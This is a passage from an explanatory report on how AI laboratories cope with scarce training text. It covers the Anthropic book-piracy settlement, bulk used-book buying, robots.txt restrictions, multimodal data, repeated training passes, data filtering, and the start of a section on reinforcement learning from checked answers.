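The ruling left the pirated copies for a trial in December 2025. A court can award up to $150,000 for each work that someone deliberately infringes. Alsup had allowed the case to go ahead on behalf of everyone who held rights in the pirated books, and the list eventually came to 482,460 titles. At the maximum award, damages would be about $72 billion, in line with the estimate of more than $70 billion in Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*. The list is much shorter than the seven million copies Anthropic had downloaded because, according to the Authors Guild, many were duplicates, and a book counted only if it had a standard identifier and met a deadline for copyright registration.

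Anthropic settled in August 2025. Under the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025), it pays $1.5 billion in two instalments of $300 million and two of $450 million, plus $3,000 for every title beyond 500,000. The $1.5 billion is about 2 percent of the theoretical maximum and roughly $3,100 a book. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on July 20, 2026. She rejected complaints that the sum was too small and awarded the lawyers a little over $101 million of the $187.5 million they requested, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026). By then owners had claimed about 91 percent of the books, AP (2026) reported. Some authors and publishers opted out and are still suing.

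The $1.5 billion settlement gave Anthropic no new text. It covers only claims about conduct up to August 25, 2025, and expressly excludes any licence to download, scan or train on copyrighted works. Authors can still sue over what the models produce. Anthropic must also destroy the pirated files, and it certified that it had not used the two pirate libraries in any commercial model, according to *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025), a statement by Lieff Cabraser, one of the law firms that represented the authors. Alsup had found that Anthropic trained some models on parts of those libraries, and the certification implies that none of those models went on sale.

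### Who is buying used books

After the ruling, and especially in 2026, second-hand booksellers in several countries reported large orders for obscure titles. From April 2026, Book Haven in Wellington received orders from a Canadian company for New Zealand cookbooks, tourist pamphlets and local histories. Its owner found that the same buyer was buying tens of thousands of books around the world and sending them all to one American warehouse, according to The Spinoff's *How AI is coming for second-hand books*. Inquisitr's *Used booksellers see mass orders for obscure titles as AI training suspected* (2026), citing a New York Times article, reports that Half Moon Books in New York's Hudson Valley went from about three online orders a day to dozens.

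Most of these buyers are anonymous. A manager at the online marketplace Alibris confirmed that it had "a couple of new bulk buyers", but TechSpot found no direct confirmation that they were AI companies. ISBNdb, a book database, had advertised orders of 1,000 to a million printed books for AI developers. On July 30, nine days after 404 Media reported the offer, the company said it was a test of market interest and denied ever buying, scanning or selling a book for AI training. Accounts such as TMTPost's, which treat ISBNdb as the hidden supplier behind the orders, therefore go beyond the evidence.

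Reporters hid a tracking device in a suspicious order of books and followed it to an Amazon warehouse in Las Vegas, where employees said they cut the bindings off books and scan them (404 Media's *We Tracked a Shipment of Rare Books*). Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it buys books through regular commercial markets and does not acquire or destroy rare or antiquarian ones.

According to TMTPost's summary of the American reporting, the buyers show no preference for subject or author, hardly care about price, and almost always order books with an ISBN, the identifying number that publishers print on most modern books. FlowingData quotes a 404 Media report that booksellers suspect the buyers are working through the whole list of ISBNs. That would make sense if the buyers want facts and writing that the web doesn't have, since a local history may be the only source for much of what it contains.

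A text's age also affects its value. ISBNdb told customers that books from before 2022 are certain to be free of machine-written text. Lorica cites a Pew Research Center finding that more than a third of web pages published since ChatGPT's release show significant signs of AI authorship. This is a shortage of text known to be written by people, which Epoch AI's count of web pages doesn't measure.

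### The arithmetic of books

Seven million books of 100,000 words each contain 700 billion words, or about 875 billion tokens. That is 0.3 percent of an effective stock of 300 trillion tokens. The stock figure counts text two to five times to allow for repeated passes, and counting the books the same way raises their share to between 0.6 and 1.5 percent. With training sets growing by 0.38 orders of magnitude a year, adding the books would delay exhaustion by two to six days.

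Buying every book in print would delay exhaustion only slightly. ISBNdb lists about 111 million titles, according to TMTPost. If each had 100,000 words and none were duplicates, they would hold about 14 trillion tokens, slightly fewer than Meta used for Llama 3. Training on them once would delay exhaustion by less than three weeks, and training on them five times would delay it by about three months.

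Books matter far more as a share of one training set. Seven million of them would make up about 6 percent of a set the size of Llama 3's, and three passes over them would raise that to roughly 17 percent, within the 15 to 20 percent that Epoch AI found in 2022. A laboratory can therefore fill the book portion of a frontier training set with a few million titles. These add very little to the total amount of text, but the laboratory hopes they will improve its quality.

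Prices point the same way:

| Price paid or offered | Per book | Per million tokens | For seven million books |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarperCollins licence | $5,000 | $40,000 | $35 billion |
| Anthropic settlement | about $3,000 | $24,000 | $21 billion |
| Offers reported by a publisher | about $10 | $80 | $70 million |

The lowest figure comes from Oli Huggins of Packt Publishing, who called such offers for permanent training licences economically unattractive, according to TMTPost. It is close to the price of a used copy. At the HarperCollins price, text equal to the effective stock would cost $12 trillion, which no laboratory could pay. At that rate, developers can afford to license only small amounts of text, chosen because they particularly want it or want to avoid a lawsuit over it.

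### Websites close their doors

While developers were buying text, website owners were restricting access to theirs. The usual tool is robots.txt, a file in which a site lists the crawlers (programs that collect web pages) it does not want. The file isn't legally enforceable, and it works only if the crawler's operator respects it. Sites can also forbid crawling or AI training in their terms of service.

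*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), a study by the volunteer researchers of the Data Provenance Initiative, audited 14,000 websites behind three open training collections, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. It used archived copies of each site's robots.txt and terms from 2016 to April 2024, and weighted sites by the number of tokens they supply. Between mid-2023 and April 2024, the share of tokens from sites that fully barred at least one major AI crawler rose from about 1 percent to between 5 and 7 percent. Among the roughly 4,000 largest sites, it rose from under 3 percent to between 20 and 33 percent. The rise was largest among news sites, from 3 percent to nearly 45 percent. Most of the increase followed the arrival of dedicated AI crawlers from OpenAI and Google, which gave site owners specific crawlers to block.

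Losing a share s of the stock brings the exhaustion date forward by −log₁₀(1 − s)/0.38 years, if nothing else changes:

| Text restricted by April 2024 | Share of tokens | Exhaustion comes earlier by |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt, whole collections | 5–7% | 3 to 4 weeks |
| robots.txt, largest sites only | 20–33% | 3 to 5½ months |
| Terms of service, whole collections | 45–55% | 8 to 11 months |

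The first row is the best estimate for Epoch AI's stock, which covers the whole web. It implies a loss of 15 to 21 trillion tokens, about 20 times what seven million books contain. The second row would apply if only the best-known sites were worth training on. The third row is a worst case, because most crawlers ignore terms of service, although a site's owner might enforce them in court.

Even the first row overstates the loss to any single developer, because Longpre and colleagues counted a site as restricted if it barred at least one AI organization. Among the largest sites in C4, owners had barred OpenAI from 25.9 percent of the tokens, Anthropic from 13.3 percent and Meta from 4.1 percent. The files also don't cover copies collected earlier. A developer with an old archive of the web loses mainly what people have written since, so the effect is worse for newcomers and for models that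 need information about recent events.

The loss has probably grown since the audit. Longpre and colleagues projected that robots.txt would restrict a further 2 to 4 percentage points of the three collections by April 2025. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers. It also has a system that answers a crawler's request with a price, which Lorica describes as still in closed beta. The New York Times, the news agency AFP and The Economist were among more than 40 new members of SPUR, a coalition that sets standards for how AI companies use and pay for news, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news*. Even if the restricted share of the whole web has tripled to 20 percent, exhaustion would come only about three months sooner.

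### Scarcity or lawsuits?

Payments of known size total about $2 billion. Roughly three quarters of that is Anthropic's settlement, which only resolved a lawsuit. Licences make up most of the rest, at more than half a billion dollars, and the tens of millions that Anthropic spent on printed books are a few percent. Including undisclosed deals and Amazon's scanning would raise the shares for licences and printed books by an unknown amount.

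The licences are hard to divide by motive because one contract covers several uses. Some were clearly responses to litigation. *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026) records that the Brazilian newspaper Folha de S.Paulo ended its suit against OpenAI with a commercial deal. With other licences, laboratories mainly buy current news to show users, which they would need even if they had unlimited text for pretraining. A fair guess is that no more than a tenth of the $2 billion went on text that laboratories wanted for pretraining and could not get otherwise, and almost none on delaying the date when public text runs out.

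Spending understates how much laboratories want good writing, however, because good writing is cheap to buy second-hand. Anthropic wanted the same books when they were free, and it kept collecting them after it started to pay. The legal risk changed where it got books and what it paid for them much more than how much it wanted them. A higher court could change the costs again. If American developers had to license books at the HarperCollins rate, the seven million that Anthropic once downloaded for free would cost $35 billion.

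## Training on images, audio and video

Licences and scanned books added well under one percent to the stock of text. Photographs, recordings and video are a much larger body of human material, and laboratories can use it in two ways. They can transcribe speech and train on the text, or they can train a single "multimodal" model on text and other media together, hoping that what it learns from pictures and sound also improves its language.

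### How pictures and sound become tokens

A language model works on tokens, so developers must turn an image or a recording into a sequence of them. *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models* (Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues, 2023) used a method that divides an image into squares of 8 by 8 pixels. An encoder network summarizes each square as a short list of numbers, then replaces that list with the closest match in a codebook of 8,192 typical lists. The match's position in the codebook is the token. This turns the 196,608 colour values in an image of 256 by 256 pixels into 1,024 tokens. A decoder network rebuilds the picture from the tokens, and developers train the whole system until the rebuilt pictures look like the originals.

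Speech is converted to tokens in much the same way. The encoder that Aghajanyan and colleagues used has a codebook of 2,000 entries and produces 50 tokens for each second of speech, about 16 times as many as a transcript would need. For images, many newer models skip the codebook and take in each square's list of numbers instead of a token.

Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, sampled their training videos at one frame a second, and the models in *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), by researchers at Meta and Oxford, represent an image as 256 tokens. At those settings, an hour of video takes about 920,000 tokens, while the words spoken in it take about 11,000. Training compute grows with the number of tokens, whether they represent images or text, so training on the frames takes about 80 times as much compute as training on the transcript.

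### Whisper and the million hours

The best-known attempt to turn speech into training text came in late 2021, when OpenAI was short of text and transcribed YouTube videos with its speech recognition program, Whisper. According to The New York Times, it trained GPT-4 on the transcripts, which covered a million hours of speech, or about 11 billion tokens. If GPT-4 trained on 13 trillion tokens, as its estimated compute suggests, the transcripts made up less than 0.1 percent of them, or less than half a percent if it trained on the transcripts five times.

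The million hours OpenAI transcribed are also a very small share of YouTube. Users upload more than 500 hours of video every minute, which adds up to a million hours in about 33 hours. Even if people talked without a pause in every video, ten years of uploads would contain about 30 trillion tokens of speech. Adding those to the 510 trillion raw tokens on the indexed web would delay exhaustion by about three and a half weeks.

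OpenAI probably wanted the transcripts for the kind of language they contain, then, rather than for their volume. They could include speech that people seldom write down, such as an interview, a lecture with questions, or someone explaining a repair while doing it. Much of this probably existed nowhere as text, so no crawler would have found it. It may also be closer to what a chatbot has to produce than most web pages are. All this is a guess, because there seems to be no public measurement of how much the transcripts improved GPT-4.

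### How much media there is

To compare images and video with text, Villalobos and colleagues counted every photograph and every second of video as about 30 tokens. An earlier study had estimated that an image holds at least as much information as three tokens of text, while image encoders often use hundreds of tokens, and 30 is roughly the geometric mean of those two extremes. The rate could easily be several times too high or too low.

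The estimate for images was 300 trillion token equivalents, which corresponds to a trillion photographs a year for ten years. It counts all photographs taken, most of which never leave their owners' phones, so the public stock must be much smaller.

The paper estimates 1,350 trillion tokens for video, but its own inputs give roughly 4,000 trillion. YouTube uploads of 500 hours a minute come to nearly a trillion seconds a year. At 30 tokens a second, ten years of uploads come to about 300 trillion tokens, three times the paper's 100 trillion. YouTube accounts for about 7 percent of web traffic, and dividing by that share gives the total for all video.

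The table shows how long each stock would delay exhaustion if a laboratory added it to the 510 trillion raw tokens of text and training sets grew by 0.38 orders of magnitude a year. The last row counts only the words spoken in the recalculated amount of video, again assuming continuous speech.

| Added to the stock of text | Token equivalents | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 300 trillion | 6 months |
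| Video, as published | 1,350 trillion | 1½ years |
| Video, recalculated | 4,000 trillion | 2½ years |
| Speech in that video | at most 420 trillion | at most 8 months |

Villalobos and colleagues concluded that images and video would not prevent a bottleneck. The error in the video figure doesn't change this conclusion, since it shifts the forecast by only about a year.

Even these delays are generous, because they assume that filtering and repeated passes affect media as they affect text, whereas repetition seems to work less well for media. Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* that a second pass over the same images is worth 63 percent of a pass over new ones, a third pass 23 percent and a fifth 3 percent.

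People can produce more video more easily than more text. Manufacturers made about 7 billion image sensors in 2020. If all of them recorded for a year, they would capture more than a thousand times the video now on the web, though most of the footage would presumably be of little use for training.

### Does it improve language?

How much information an image holds is a different matter from how much language a model can learn from it. On the second point Villalobos and colleagues cited Aghajanyan and colleagues, who ran more than 250 experiments on seven kinds of data, including text, images, speech and code. Their models had between 8 million and 30 billion parameters and trained on 5 to 100 billion tokens. For a model trained on equal parts of two media, they proposed

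loss = average of the two separate losses − C + A/N^α + B/D^β

C is the maximum gain from information that the two media share. The last two terms represent the harm from making the media compete inside one model, and they shrink as the number of parameters N and the total number of tokens D grow. Small models therefore do worse on a mixture than on each medium separately, and large enough ones do better. For speech and text, the formula predicted a break-even point of about 28 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens. The team then trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, and it beat the average of a speech model and a text model of the same size. But that score is an average over both media, so all of the improvement could have been in speech.

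The useful test for the forecasts is to keep the amount of text fixed, add other media and see whether the model gets better at ordinary text. Several teams did this in 2026. Tong and colleagues trained one model on 520 billion tokens of text and others on the same text plus about 520 billion tokens of media. Doubling the tokens barely changed performance on text. On held-out web pages, text with video did slightly better than text alone, and text with captioned images did worst. On a less typical collection of notes, every mixture did a little worse than text alone.

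*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* held text at 50 billion tokens and added up to 200 billion tokens of captioned images. Scores on language tests fell slightly as the image data increased. Adding text to a fixed amount of image data, however, improved every kind of visual understanding the team measured.

Khandelwal and colleagues found greater harm to language performance from training on images. They fitted a formula to 268 training runs, with models of up to 8.3 billion parameters and up to 150 billion tokens, and estimated that each image token cancelled the benefit of about half a text token. In their example, adding 100 billion image tokens to a trillion text tokens cancels the benefit of about 51 billion text tokens, though these quantities are well outside the range of their runs. Audio had no reliable effect on language performance.

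The Meta researchers attribute the harm from images mainly to the captions, which differ from the prose in an ordinary training set. Khandelwal and colleagues' formula also includes a penalty for sharing one model's parameters among several media.

*More Than Seeing* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), from Tencent and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, describes a cleaner experiment that separates the effect of images from that of their captions. The team trained pairs of models at six sizes, the largest using 3 billion parameters for each token, on 250 billion tokens of text and 75 billion tokens of images and accompanying text. One model in each pair received the images, while the other received blank padding in their place, with the same captions in the same order. The content of the images neither helped nor hurt the models' general language ability. Loss on ordinary text differed between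 the two by 0.006 percent on average and never by more than 0.13 percent.

That result fits the explanation that captions cause the damage, but doesn't prove it, because the models in *More Than Seeing* had to predict only text. Those of Khandelwal and colleagues also had to predict image tokens, which probably takes up more of a model's capacity. Tong and colleagues found less interference when they gave text and images separate layers in part of the network.

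Images did help with spatial reasoning in language. Wu and colleagues tested their models on questions posed entirely in words, such as where an object ends up or how to stack blocks into a given tower. The largest model trained on images got 44.3 percent right, against 39.9 percent for the one trained on padding. On the block puzzles the scores were 27.6 and 21.0 percent. The advantage was uneven across model sizes, at 3.6 points for one of the smallest models and about 1.2 for two larger ones, so some of it may be chance. But in an earlier study by much of the same team, *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), models trained on images also did better on text-only questions about mazes and maps, though they did about equally well on 16 text benchmarks overall.

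In the same earlier study, adding 30 percent as many image and caption tokens as text tokens raised the total compute needed to match a text-only model's loss by about 17 percent.

Media with no text attached may be worth even less. In *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) fixed the amount of each medium and varied how many examples contained both. Only the paired examples helped models learn anything that depended on combining the two. Their models were small classifiers, some of which recognized spoken and written digits, so the finding might not carry over to language models. If it does, a few hundred trillion tokens' worth of uncaptioned photographs would teach a model little about how words relate to what they describe.

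None of the experiments with a fixed amount of text reproduced the conditions of a laboratory that has run out of it. The largest models in them saw between about 30 and 350 tokens of text for every parameter in use, against 20 for compute-optimal training, so more text, like other media, would have helped them only modestly. The 30-billion-parameter model of 2023 had fewer than two tokens per parameter, and it did gain from mixing speech and text, at least on the averaged score. Other media may help more when text is scarce. On present evidence, though, they add a few skills, mostly spatial, and can't replace much text.

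### Why laboratories build multimodal models

A shortage of text would therefore be a poor reason to train on pictures and sound, and the companies gave other reasons. When Google announced Gemini in December 2023, it described the model as natively multimodal, meaning that Google had trained it on several media from the start. Google argued that the usual method, training a separate component for each medium and joining them afterwards, produced models that could describe images but struggled with more complex reasoning.

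The evidence for that argument is mixed. In 2025, Shukor and colleagues trained 457 models on images and text. According to Ma and Narayanan's summary of the study, small models did better when they combined images and text early, but design made little difference in large models.

OpenAI presented GPT-4o in May 2024 as a step towards more natural conversation with a computer. ChatGPT's earlier voice mode had passed speech through a chain of three models, which took three to five seconds to answer and lost the speaker's tone of voice. GPT-4o answered in about a third of a second.

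Neither announcement mentioned a shortage of text, though a company might prefer not to mention one, and Amodei had declined in 2023 to say whether images and video were among his ways around the problem. But companies would have reason to build models that can see and talk even if text were plentiful.

Scarcity does appear as a motive in research papers. Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, write that high-quality text is "finite and approaching exhaustion", and offer this as a practical reason to train on vision, after first arguing that text is only a simplified description of the world. They cite Sutskever for the shortage rather than a forecast. Their results give this motive little support, since the extra media mostly improved the models' abilities with images.

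In March 2026, OpenAI was reported to be giving up video to free computing power. It did close Sora, its video generator, less than a year after launching the app, and computing power was plainly part of the reason. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company wanted the resources for more profitable work, and CNN's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video app just months after launch* reports that OpenAI spoke of trade-offs on products that are expensive to run. OpenAI planned to end access through the app and website on April 26 and through its API on September 24, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*. It also decided against offering video generation in ChatGPT, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026).

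OpenAI closed the Sora app but kept the research. A spokesperson told Engadget, for *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*, that the Sora team would continue to work on simulating the world in order to advance robotics. The closure suggests that compute was scarcer than training data, although it is not evidence about the training of language models, because Sora used compute to make videos for customers. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) describes all the leading AI companies as short of processing power for both research and products. At that time, the largest disclosed training sets still used only a small part of the public text.

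Robotics has a stronger case than language modelling for needing video, because the internet never held a large body of robot experience to train on. According to Lorica, one company has reported training on more than a million hours of human video, about as much as OpenAI transcribed from YouTube. Robot makers want the movements rather than the words, and they have to convert the footage before they can train on it. Another project took about 1,900 hours of first-person video, mapped the people's actions onto robot bodies, drew robot arms into the picture and produced more than 18,000 hours of training data.

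## Getting more from the same text

A laboratory can also get more out of the public text it already has by training on it several times or by getting better at picking out the useful part. Epoch AI moved its forecast exhaustion date from 2024 to 2028 largely because of research on these two methods.

### Repeated passes

Until 2023, most developers of large language models trained on their text once, and some researchers advised against repeating it. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) tested that advice with more than 400 training runs in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They cited Epoch AI's forecast that high-quality English text would run out by 2024, and asked what developers should do then. Their models had between 10 million and 9 billion parameters and made up to 1,500 passes over extracts from C4. In one set of runs, they kept the model's size and the total number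 of tokens constant and varied how many tokens were distinct. An 8.7-billion-parameter model that made four passes over 44 billion tokens finished with a loss only 0.5 percent higher than a model of the same size that trained once on 178 billion.

Up to about four passes, then, repeated text was nearly as good as new text. Gains continued until about 16 passes and then faded quickly. Muennighoff and colleagues summarized this in a formula for D′, the amount of fresh text that would have been equally useful:

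D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a constant estimated at about 15. The last column of the table shows how much the extra passes would delay exhaustion, compared with a single pass, if training sets grow by 0.38 orders of magnitude a year.

| Passes | Worth as much fresh text as | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 × the distinct text | 9 months |
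| 4 | 3.7 × | 1½ years |
| 8 | 6.6 × | 2 years |
| 16 | 10.5 × | 2¾ years |
| unlimited | 16 × | 3¼ years |

Epoch AI's effective stock already includes a factor of two to five for repetition, so by this formula even unlimited passes over the text would delay its forecast exhaustion date by only another 1.3 to 2.4 years.

Even that is optimistic, because in the formula the benefit of more passes can only level off, whereas in practice too many passes make a model worse. The formula underestimated the final loss of models trained for 44 passes. Chai and Xiong (2026) found in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* that about a quarter of the repeated runs they could check ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same text.

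Chai and Xiong found that a token in a second pass was worth 87 to 102 percent of a fresh one. The average value of the repeats fell to half after four or five passes in models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter. Models trained on more tokens per parameter can therefore repeat their text more often. But if a laboratory has used up the public text and then enlarges its model, that ratio falls and repetition becomes less useful. When Chai and Xiong trained models of different sizes on the same billion tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 at 127 million parameters to about four at 2 billion. Code could also be repeated fewer times than books. These models were far smaller than frontier models, and Chai and Xiong used none of the usual techniques for limiting memorization, which would probably have allowed more passes.

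Many recent large models use a mixture-of-experts design, which seems to suffer more from repetition. These models use only some of their parameters for each token, which saves compute. Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, compared them with ordinary models that used equal compute. At 80 million active parameters, the ordinary models could make eight passes over the same text with little harm, while the mixture-of-experts models began to suffer at four and had lost their advantage by 32. The damage depended on the total number of parameters, including those idle for any given token. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, greatly reduced the damage, but no method fully matched fresh text.

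Repetition is nevertheless common. In 2020, before any exhaustion forecast, GPT-3 made 3.4 passes over Wikipedia during training but less than one over its web text. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) describes two models that each made four passes over about 570 billion tokens of carefully selected web pages. The developers had found that this could work better than a single pass over a larger collection of lower average quality. They had more web text available and chose not to use it, so they were not repeating text because of a general shortage.

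### Finding the good pages

The code of a web page includes menus, advertisements and cookie notices, and much of this clutter remains in the plain-text version that Common Crawl supplies. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, got a clearly better model when they extracted the text again from the original pages. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, found that better extraction raised a small model's average score on 22 tests from 20.7 to about 24, on a scale where zero means random guessing and 100 means perfect answers.

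The next steps remove spam, badly formatted pages and duplicates. To remove duplicates, Penedo and colleagues first deleted every page that also appeared in a newer snapshot of the web, which removed up to 90 percent of the oldest snapshots. In a 2013 snapshot, the remaining pages were worse than the deleted ones, with more advertisements and lists of keywords. They got better results by removing duplicates only within each snapshot, which kept 20 trillion tokens instead of 4 trillion.

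The remaining text still varies widely in quality, so developers train a classifier, a small program that scores each page. Li and colleagues trained theirs, fastText, on about 400,000 documents, half examples of good text and half ordinary web pages. It looks at words and pairs of neighbouring words and in effect learns how strongly each one indicates good text. It needs little enough computation to run over billions of pages. The developer then keeps every page above a chosen score.

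The choice of good examples matters most. For GPT-3, OpenAI used Wikipedia, books and web pages that Reddit users had linked to, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). Li and colleagues' model scored 37.5 with similar examples, and 41.0 with answers to instructions and popular posts from a Reddit forum that explains things in simple language. Keeping the top 10 percent of pages worked better than keeping 15 or 20 percent. They thus reduced a pool of 240 trillion tokens to the 3.8 trillion of DCLM-Baseline, an openly available collection.

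Penedo and colleagues had Llama 3 rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then trained a small classifier to imitate the ratings. Keeping only the pages the classifier scored 3 or higher reduced their collection from 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. A model trained on the selected pages scored 37 percent on MMLU, compared with 33 percent for one trained on the same number of tokens from the full collection.

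### Why the web beat the library

Developers used to mix in books, papers and encyclopedias because they had no easy way to find equally good pages on the web. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) showed that well-filtered web text could match the GPT-3 models without any of these sources. Li and colleagues later measured the effect by replacing a third of several web collections with Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, code and Stack Exchange questions. The score rose by 2.2 points for C4, the oldest of the collections, and by 1.4 for RefinedWeb, but fell by 1.2 for DCLM-Baseline, because its web text was already better on average than the hand-picked sources.

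This applies to the general-knowledge tests that Li and colleagues used. Models trained only on DCLM-Baseline did worse on mathematics and programming, and the team added specialized collections for its largest run.

Classifiers also select for style. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) found that a classifier built with Li and colleagues' recipe gave some well-written news articles almost no chance of being good text. The classifier's training examples of good text were mostly questions and answers, while its ordinary examples included news. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) compared the thousand websites that supplied the most approved pages under one popular classifier with the thousand under another, and found only 368 on both lists. The size of the high-quality stock therefore depends on who trains the classifier, and some of what a filter discards is good writing in a style unlike the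 classifier's good examples.

### Data against model design

In September 2026, Patel and Han compared how much pretraining had gained from better text with how much it had gained from better models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe for building and training a model and one public text collection. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The collections ran from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens of pages linked from Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, a heavily filtered selection from the whole web. They trained combinations of recipe and collection at compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and looked for the best model size and learning rate at each budget.

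Patel and Han compared the models' scores on OLMES, a group of ten fairly easy sets of mostly multiple-choice questions, because the models had trained on different text and their losses were not comparable. They calculated how much less compute a newer model recipe or text collection needed to match an older one's score. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better text had cut the compute by a factor of 12.0, or 1.51 per year, and six years of better models had cut it by a factor of 3.7, or 1.24 per year.

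The gains from the text and the model were largely independent. In a grid of all 49 combinations, fixed effects for the text and the model together explained 88 percent of the variation in scores. But changing both gave a gain of about 1.57 times a year, or 15 times over the period, far less than the 44 times expected from multiplying the separate gains.

Epoch AI researchers had estimated gains of about threefold a year in pretraining, twice as fast as Patel and Han's combined figure. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* had already suggested that better data accounts for most of the gains usually credited to algorithms. Patel and Han's experiment supports that suggestion, at least at small scale, but does not confirm the size of the gains.

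The choice of test somewhat favours the text side. The Pile, a collection from 2020 that includes patents, court opinions and parliamentary debates, did much worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because such material helps little with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. Many web filters, by contrast, select explanatory prose similar to the text that raises scores on these tests. A programming test might have ranked the collections differently.

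Patel and Han warn against applying the result to large models, which may depend less on text quality. Their biggest runs used only about a two-millionth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4. They also think the main value of new model designs has been to make enormous training runs possible by preventing numerical failures and using memory better, a benefit that barely shows up in a comparison of small runs.

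The text improvements Patel and Han measured came mostly from better selection out of the same web archive, which cannot go on indefinitely. They leave open whether synthetic data can take over. If it can't, they expect the main source of pretraining progress to stall, though they have no particular reason to think so. One test they propose is to take a small amount of good text and see whether enlarging it with synthetic data works better than repeating it. Kim and colleagues ran a test of this kind with rewritten pages, and rewriting worked better than repetition, but only in a 300-million-parameter model.

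### Stricter filters mean more passes

A developer who discards more text has to repeat the rest more often to fill a training run of the same length. The table shows this for the 240-trillion-token pool from which Li and colleagues built their collection. The longer run is about the size at which Epoch AI expects training to exhaust the public stock. The middle row assumes that the developer keeps 13 percent of the text, the share that passed RefinedWeb's filters in a sample of the pool.

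| Filter | Distinct tokens | Passes in a run of 13 trillion tokens | Passes in a run of 400 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 240 trillion | less than 1 | 1.7 |
| RefinedWeb's filters | 31 trillion | less than 1 | 13 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 3.8 trillion | 3.4 | 105 |

For a run the size of GPT-4's, the strictest filter does little harm, since training on the same text three or four times works nearly as well as training on new text. With the same filter, the longer run would need far more passes than anyone has found useful.

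Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested how far a developer should loosen the filter as compute grows. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from the unfiltered pool, made five filtered versions of it, and trained models of several sizes on each for as many passes as helped. At 15 million parameters, models trained on the unfiltered text did worse than those trained on most of the filtered versions, however long they trained. From 330 million parameters upward, the unfiltered text produced better models than all five filtered versions, given enough passes. Large models even benefited from added documents with their words in random order, perhaps because a scrambled sentence about the capital of France still contains both "France" and "Paris".

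The larger the pool, the more compute it took for unfiltered text to outperform filtered text. Mohri and colleagues extrapolated to all 240 trillion tokens and estimated that unfiltered text would overtake RefinedWeb's filtered text at about 10³⁰ FLOP, some 2,000 times their figure for current frontier runs. Their experiments used pools of at most 10 billion tokens, so this is a long extrapolation. They expect filtering to remain important wherever compute is the limiting factor.

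Less extreme comparisons also favour looser filters when good text is scarce. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), adding somewhat worse pages worked better than repeating the top 1 percent, except when the pool was very small. Jha and colleagues found that one pass over unfiltered text worked better than 32 passes over strictly filtered text, and thought an intermediate filter would probably do better than either.

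The main contrary evidence comes from German, for which there is much less text. In *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), a model that repeated a small, dense selection stayed ahead of one that was always given new text, even well beyond four passes. But this study measured test scores at a limited compute budget, whereas Mohri and colleagues measured the lowest loss that any amount of compute could reach. A strict filter can be right for a limited budget even if it is wrong for reaching the lowest loss. Some developers change the filter during training. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes tightening the threshold in stages, until the last phase kept only the top 35 percent of pages by educational score.

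A looser filter would enlarge the effective stock just as text became scarce. Dropping Epoch AI's quality filter would delay exhaustion by one and a half to two and a half years, as would rewriting every page the filter discards. A laboratory could not expect the full delay, because the run that exhausts the stock would use about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a twentieth of the compute at which Mohri and colleagues expect unfiltered text to train better models than filtered text. Their pool of text also dates from before 2023 and contains little written by AI. They are unsure whether the larger amount in newer web pages will do harm.

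## Replacing text with tasks

Synthetic data, licensed data, video and better filters all begin with material that people have written or recorded. Reinforcement learning needs far less of this material. A laboratory gives a pretrained model a problem, lets it try many times, and has a program check which attempts succeeded. The model then trains on its own attempts, so the amount of training material depends on computing power and the supply of problems and hardly at all on the size of the web.

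### How a model learns from a task

Take a competition problem in mathematics whose answer is 204. The model writes 16 solutions, which differ because it chooses each token partly at random. A program compares each final answer with 204 and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. Suppose four solutions match, so that the average reward is 0.25. Each attempt then gets a weight:

weight = reward − average reward

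The four correct solutions get +0.75 each and the twelve wrong ones −0.25. Training then makes every token in the correct solutions more probable and every token in the wrong ones less probable, in proportion to these weights. Over many thousands of problems, the model learns to write more of the steps that tend to lead to right answers, such as checking a result or dropping an approach that isn't working.

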